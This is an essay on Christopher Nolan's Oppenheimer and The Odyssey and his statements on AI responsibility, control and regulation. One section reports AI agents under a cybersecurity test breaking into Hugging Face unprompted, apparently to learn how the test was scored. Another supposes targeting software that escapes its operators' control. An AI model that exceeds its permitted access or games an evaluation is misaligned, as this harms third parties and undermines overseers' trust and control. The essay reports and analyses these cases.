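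The first reason explains why there is no scene set in Hiroshima, but it doesn't fully explain why the film shows no Japanese victims. Oppenheimer attends a slideshow of them and looks away. The camera could have shown what he was avoiding and left his point of view only for a moment, but Nolan keeps it on his face. This is sharp characterisation of a man who can't look at the results of his work, but it also spares the audience from seeing them. In the victory speech, Oppenheimer imagines skin peeling off a young woman in his own crowd at Los Alamos, played by Nolan's daughter Flora. The scene brings the horror home to Americans by showing it happen to one of them.

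Another problem with the argument from horror films is that it relies on viewers to imagine what they don't see, and Nolan had decided at the outset that he couldn't count on younger viewers to fear nuclear weapons at all. Still, the film does address the use of the bomb on civilians, even if it doesn't show the victims. Gaulkin (2023), who reviewed it for the *Bulletin*, noted that its longest scenes are debates about moral and political questions, including this one.

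NTI's essay makes a related complaint, that the film's Oppenheimer never clearly reckons with his guilt. Nolan would probably say that the real man didn't either. Oppenheimer never specifically apologised for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Nolan thinks he acted afterwards like someone "truly possessed by guilt". In the film, a lawyer at the 1954 hearing asks Oppenheimer when he developed such strong moral convictions about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer answers that it was when he realised "we would use whatever weapon we had".

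Oppenheimer's passivity at the hearing could be penance or calculation. When his wife asks whether he thought the world would forgive him if he let them tar and feather him, he says only, "We'll see." Nolan told the BFI that, in his interpretation, Oppenheimer chose to be a passive martyr because history would remember him more kindly, and that this worked. Cillian Murphy, who plays Oppenheimer, saw the character somewhat differently.

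### *The Odyssey*

Odysseus, Nolan's next hero, has a similar burden and talks about it more openly. In Nolan's version of Homer's Odyssey, he wins the Trojan War with the wooden horse and then can't live with what he did. By offering the horse as a gift, the Greeks broke what the film calls Zeus' law, the duty of hosts and strangers to treat each other with respect. Odysseus believes he has brought down a civilisation.

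Nolan confirmed that the parallel between Odysseus and Oppenheimer was deliberate when Dockterman (2026), in *Christopher Nolan on Helen, Athena, and His New Ending for The Odyssey*, suggested that both were brilliant men who made a devastating tool and then struggled with guilt. A friend warns Odysseus early on that his cleverness will get him into trouble. Nolan said the link with *Oppenheimer* is that "just because you *can* doesn't mean you *should*". According to GamesRadar+, he told an audience in November that he had recently found a note he scribbled while writing the last scenes, in which he described them as the ending of all his films rolled into one. In those scenes, Odysseus sails away from Ithaca with the memory of Troy, while the society around him seems close to collapse.

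Nolan seems to have brought this mood from the earlier film. Movieplayer.it's *Christopher Nolan a ruota libera* reports that, in an interview in Beijing, he described *Oppenheimer* as basically a film about the end of the world and said he had carried that sensibility into *The Odyssey*. He told *USA Today* that he had been glad to stop thinking about nuclear war but had not quite escaped it.

NTI's essay argues that Nolan has given Odysseus the reckoning he never gave Oppenheimer, and that the Trojan horse and the Manhattan Project came from the same tunnel vision, in which killing civilians was an acceptable way to win. Parts of this interpretation go beyond anything Nolan has confirmed. For instance, the essay treats the killing of a priestess played by Zendaya as the death of Athena and of wisdom. When Dockterman asked Nolan whether this character was a goddess or a product of Odysseus'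 guilt, he refused to say because he thinks it unfair to define the experience for the audience.

The essay is right that *The Odyssey* is more direct about guilt, but Odysseus is also easier to judge. He thought of the horse, and he was there when the Greeks used it to enter a city full of people. Oppenheimer led the work on a bomb that other men decided to drop, after a race he had good reason to fear losing. "Can doesn't mean should" is a fair judgment on the horse, but a physicist in 1943 who believed Heisenberg was working on the same problem could not have used it to decide whether to go to Los Alamos.

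## What Nolan has said about AI, 2023 to 2026

*Oppenheimer* opened less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, and Nolan told Terry Gross that he had spent much of the film's press tour talking about artificial intelligence. In WFDD's transcript, he moves directly from fallout to AI, saying that scientists had let loose something they only partly understood and that he found it frightening that "it's going on today". From 2023 to 2026, his main idea has consistently been that AI is a tool and that the people who make and use it must answer for what it does.

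### A tool with people behind it

Nolan set out the idea in June 2023, when Streshinsky interviewed him for *WIRED*. He treated the bomb as the best analogy for AI. However, Thiessen reports in *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI* that he does not think AI compares with the bomb as a turning point in history. He also told Gross that nuclear weapons are "singular in their ability to instantly destroy life on Earth". So he is comparing the position of AI researchers with that of the scientists who built the bomb, which doesn't imply that he thinks AI is as dangerous.

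He also thinks AI researchers can't say, as the atomic physicists did, that they have only revealed a fact of nature, because what they make is artificial. But they can still use the physicists' other argument, that somebody else was bound to get there, since it applies to inventions as well as discoveries. An AI company can say that a rival will build the same system next year.

Nolan's main worry in the interview was what he called the "abdication of responsibility". He thinks companies already use the word "algorithm" to avoid responsibility. A bank that turns down a loan, for example, can tell the customer that the algorithm decided, even though somebody at the bank chose that algorithm and agreed to follow its results. AI makes this excuse more convincing because people will more readily believe that a very powerful machine made the decision. Nolan said the biggest danger is that people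 credit AI with "godlike characteristics" and so excuse themselves. He compared this to the old human habit of making false idols, according to /Film's *Christopher Nolan Pulls A James Cameron, Says Don't Trust A.I*.

TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Is Optimistic About Potential Benefits of AI in Filmmaking* reports that Nolan called machine learning an extraordinary step forward in visual effects, useful for painting out the wires on a stunt performer, for example. But he expects "huge problems" if we give AI the status of a human being, as the law did with corporations.

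Corporate personhood is less one-sided than Nolan's comparison suggests. It can protect a company's owners, but it also gives an injured customer somebody to sue. An AI system with the same status would have no money unless someone gave it some, so the arrangement would protect its makers while leaving its victims with very little.

### The researchers' "Oppenheimer moment"

On 15 July 2023, the day before the anniversary of the Trinity test, Nolan took part in a panel after a preview screening in New York. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* lists the other panelists as Kai Bird, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and Kip Thorne, and Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Weiss's *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own "Oppenheimer Moment"* reports that Nolan told them leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer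 Moment'". He meant the point when the makers of a powerful technology have to face their responsibility for its effects.

Nolan named none of these researchers, either on the panel or when he repeated the line on *Fresh Air*, this time attributing it to "a lot of the researchers in AI". Nobody can therefore check how many there were, or whether they meant the comparison to Oppenheimer as a confession or a boast, since it is flattering as well as troubling. The phrase was still in use in March 2026, when the venture capital firm a16z published an essay on AI's "Oppenheimer moment".

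The moderator, Chuck Todd of NBC, asked whether people in Silicon Valley understood the implications of AI. Nolan replied, "They say that they do and that's helpful." He hoped that Oppenheimer's story would at least make them pause and ask who was accountable.

Nolan was most worried about weapons. He expected AI to become part of defence systems and feared that people would one day put it in charge of nuclear weapons. If we let anyone claim that the AI is a separate entity from the person programming or using it, he said, "then we're doomed". He had complained to *WIRED* that AI weapons had been a visible problem for years and that journalists became interested only when a chatbot could write articles.

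Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* reports that Nolan applied the same principle to Hollywood's labour disputes, in which AI was one of the main points of disagreement. Two days earlier, cast members had walked out of the London premiere in support of the actors' strike. In these disputes, the studios he works for were the ones that might use AI to avoid responsibility. He told Gross that companies had, to some degree, taken advantage of changes in technology and that contracts had to catch up.

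### Control, release and regulation

Nolan told the *Guardian* in July 2023 that he saw strong parallels between Oppenheimer and the scientists who were worried about AI, but he doubted that anyone could control AI in the way governments have tried to control nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes a massive industrial process that uses many materials, workers and space, so other countries have a fair chance of noticing. Nolan thought AI needed no such process. He also had doubts about the United Nations, which Oppenheimer had hoped would become powerful enough to control nuclear weapons.

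Neither way of releasing AI satisfied Nolan. A company can keep a model closed, running it on its own computers and selling access, or release it openly, so that anyone can download and change it. The public has to trust a company that keeps its model closed, much as Oppenheimer's audiences had to trust him about facts he couldn't reveal. Once a company releases a model openly, it can never take it back. This is the toothpaste problem Nolan carried over from *Tenet*, and it applies even more exactly to a file on the internet than to the bomb.

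In November, Nolan was honoured at a ceremony in Washington by the Federation of American Scientists (2023), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded after the war. It also honoured Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, who were then helping to run a series of private forums on AI for the Senate. Nolan and Young discussed regulation. In June, Nolan had told *WIRED* that technology companies were being "very disingenuous" when they invited governments to regulate them. He argued that politicians lack the specialist knowledge, so the companies can ask for rules, carry on as before, and point out later that nobody ordered them to stop.

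Nolan may well be right about some companies' motives, but it is hard to see whom he would trust to write the rules. He distrusts the companies' requests for regulation, thinks elected officials don't know enough, and believes governments were never going to let the scientists decide. Bird answered on the New York panel that society needs scientists to advise it as public intellectuals. The Senate forums were a modest attempt at something similar, putting senators in a room with people who understood the technology. A company's request for regulation can be both sincere and self-serving, so a better test is whether the company accepts rules that work against its interests.

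Nolan has never proposed an AI policy of his own. When Andersen interviewed him for *The Atlantic* that month and suggested that he was as conflicted about technology as Oppenheimer, Nolan replied that the conflict many people feel is "inherently dramatic".

### A horse made of glass

In July 2026, Hugo Travers, a French journalist who publishes on YouTube as HugoDécrypte, asked Nolan whether AI might be like the Trojan horse, something people welcome into their daily lives before it turns into something darker. Nolan laughed and called AI "a Trojan horse that everyone knows the Greeks are inside". He added that the horse was transparent and "made of glass", Dawn reports.

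Nolan said he had never seen a technology advance so quickly, with so much enthusiasm from business, while the public rejected it so completely. Young people had impressed him most. They had coined the term "AI slop" for low-quality generated material, and he noticed "a sort of disdain for things AI", according to the Oman Observer. He still expected AI to provide useful imaging tools for filmmakers, but he dismissed the idea that it would replace people wholesale. According to TechSpot, he sees limited room for generative AI in film because practical effects and a more human approach are coming back. He isn't a neutral observer, since he is president of the Directors Guild of America, which negotiated some protections against generative AI in its latest contract.

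Nolan called the public's scepticism healthy. He said technology will always bring great gifts, but people should be sceptical of both the gifts and the motives of those who give them. Сизов (2026), in *Режисер фільму «Одіссея» Крістофер Нолан називає штучний інтелект очевидним «троянським конем»*, a Ukrainian version of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, notes that Nolan did not specify the threat. This leaves a gap in his Trojan horse metaphor, because everybody can see inside the horse but he doesn't say what they see.

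Seeing what is inside a glass Trojan horse also protects people only if they keep it out. Many people who scorn AI videos still use chatbots at work, and companies can install AI systems whether or not the public likes them. Suspicion of a company's motives is useful, but people can't predict from it what the company's system will do.

### Two different fears

In the legend of the Trojan horse, the danger is the soldiers inside, so the image suits Nolan's view that people are the danger in AI. Many AI researchers have a different fear, that the systems themselves will escape human control. Nolan has relayed this fear without adopting it. In 2023 an AFP story carried by Prothom Alo attributed it to "some" people, not to Nolan, and Quartz had him describing unnamed experts who were afraid of AI getting out of hand.

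The two fears call for different remedies. Suppose an army lets software choose its targets. If the software picks a hospital and the general blames the software, that is the problem Nolan fears, and the solution is to hold the general responsible. But if the software starts choosing targets that neither the general nor the manufacturer wanted, and they can't switch it off, the attacks would go on even if everyone involved accepted full responsibility.

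Accountability helps indirectly with the second problem, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one. But the threat of punishment doesn't give engineers the knowledge to build a controllable system, and it can't be carried out after a disaster that leaves no courts. A nuclear war started by AI, which is Nolan's worst case, might be such a disaster.

Nolan seems to assume that saying an AI system acts by itself excuses its makers. But its makers may still be responsible, just as a dog's owner may be responsible when the dog bites a visitor, even though nobody told it to bite.

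### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A real case of this kind occurred in the same month as the interview with Travers. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

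Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. "Tool" is a poor description of what happened, because a tool in the ordinary sense does nothing until someone picks it up. The glass horse is a poor one too, since it took an investigation to establish what the agents had been doing.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Los Angeles Times* reported, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On that argument, OpenAI is responsible even though nobody there ordered the break-in, because the company should have foreseen something like it. The court has yet to rule on this argument. But the lawsuit shows that a government can pursue the maker of an AI system even when the system did more than follow orders. Nolan's principle of accountability is therefore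 easier to reconcile with the case than his description of AI is.

It was also an easy case for the principle. Nolan wants to hold responsible whoever wields, programs or deploys the AI, and here OpenAI did all three. Responsibility is harder to assign with an open model, because one company may publish it, someone else may remove its safeguards, and a third person may use it to attack a hospital. All of them have some responsibility, but a judge would need more than "hold people accountable" to decide how to divide it.

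### Whether to leave

Nolan's other claim is about the makers' duties. He asks little of researchers beyond thinking about their responsibilities, and has never told them what to do next. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was much more definite on 8 October 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies that build the most advanced systems. Nolan did not name the researchers he spoke of, but Bengio is a leading figure in the field who has publicly asked what its members owe the world. His appeal also suggests that having the question "in the conversation", which Nolan found helpful in 2023, was not enough.

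Neither Joseph Rotblat nor Oppenheimer stopped what he objected to, so the Manhattan Project doesn't settle whether Bengio is right. Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work continued. Oppenheimer stayed, argued from inside the government after the war, and lost his clearance.

An AI researcher who resigns today has some advantages over Rotblat. Wartime secrecy doesn't prevent a public explanation, and rival companies compete hard for a fairly small number of experts, so losing several at once would hurt. But the staff who stayed would be the less worried ones, which would make the company less likely to anticipate the next break-in. Much depends on whether safety staff can stop a release. If they can, they should probably stay and use that power, but if they can only write a memo, Bengio has the better argument.

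### Factories, copies and the United Nations

Nolan's claim that AI needs no massive industrial process is wrong about the most advanced systems. The largest data centres, such as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, need power on the scale of a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Companies don't build data centres this large in secret, and outside researchers such as Epoch AI can estimate their size.

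But he is right about what happens once a model is finished. The model is a file, and if its maker releases it openly, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Many people can run the smaller models on a single computer. In a speech to the UN, reproduced on the AI policy group CAIDP's page *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, the speaker said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". Someone who copies a model has the complete model, whereas a country that steals the design of a bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium for every bomb it builds.

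Inspectors could therefore do for large data centres some of what they do for nuclear plants, although they couldn't tell just from seeing the chips what the owners were training, and the same chips can do harmless work. They would have to act before a model is released, because they could do very little about copies afterwards. Nolan's argument is a strong objection to controlling models that are already public, but a much weaker one to controlling the next and most powerful models.

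His doubts about the UN are better founded. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. The UN had already convened a panel of 40 experts in February and held a Global Dialogue on AI in July, and it plans another conference in May 2027. The Stack calls this pace unprecedented for the UN but notes that the UN has very limited power to enforce whatever countries agree.

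Enforcement would depend on governments, which disagree on the aim. At a summit in New Delhi in February, the Trump administration stood out for opposing centralised regulation of generative AI, according to Common Dreams (2026). In the 1940s, the Soviet Union's refusal was enough to defeat international control of the bomb. The objection in New Delhi came from the United States, where Colossus 2 is located.
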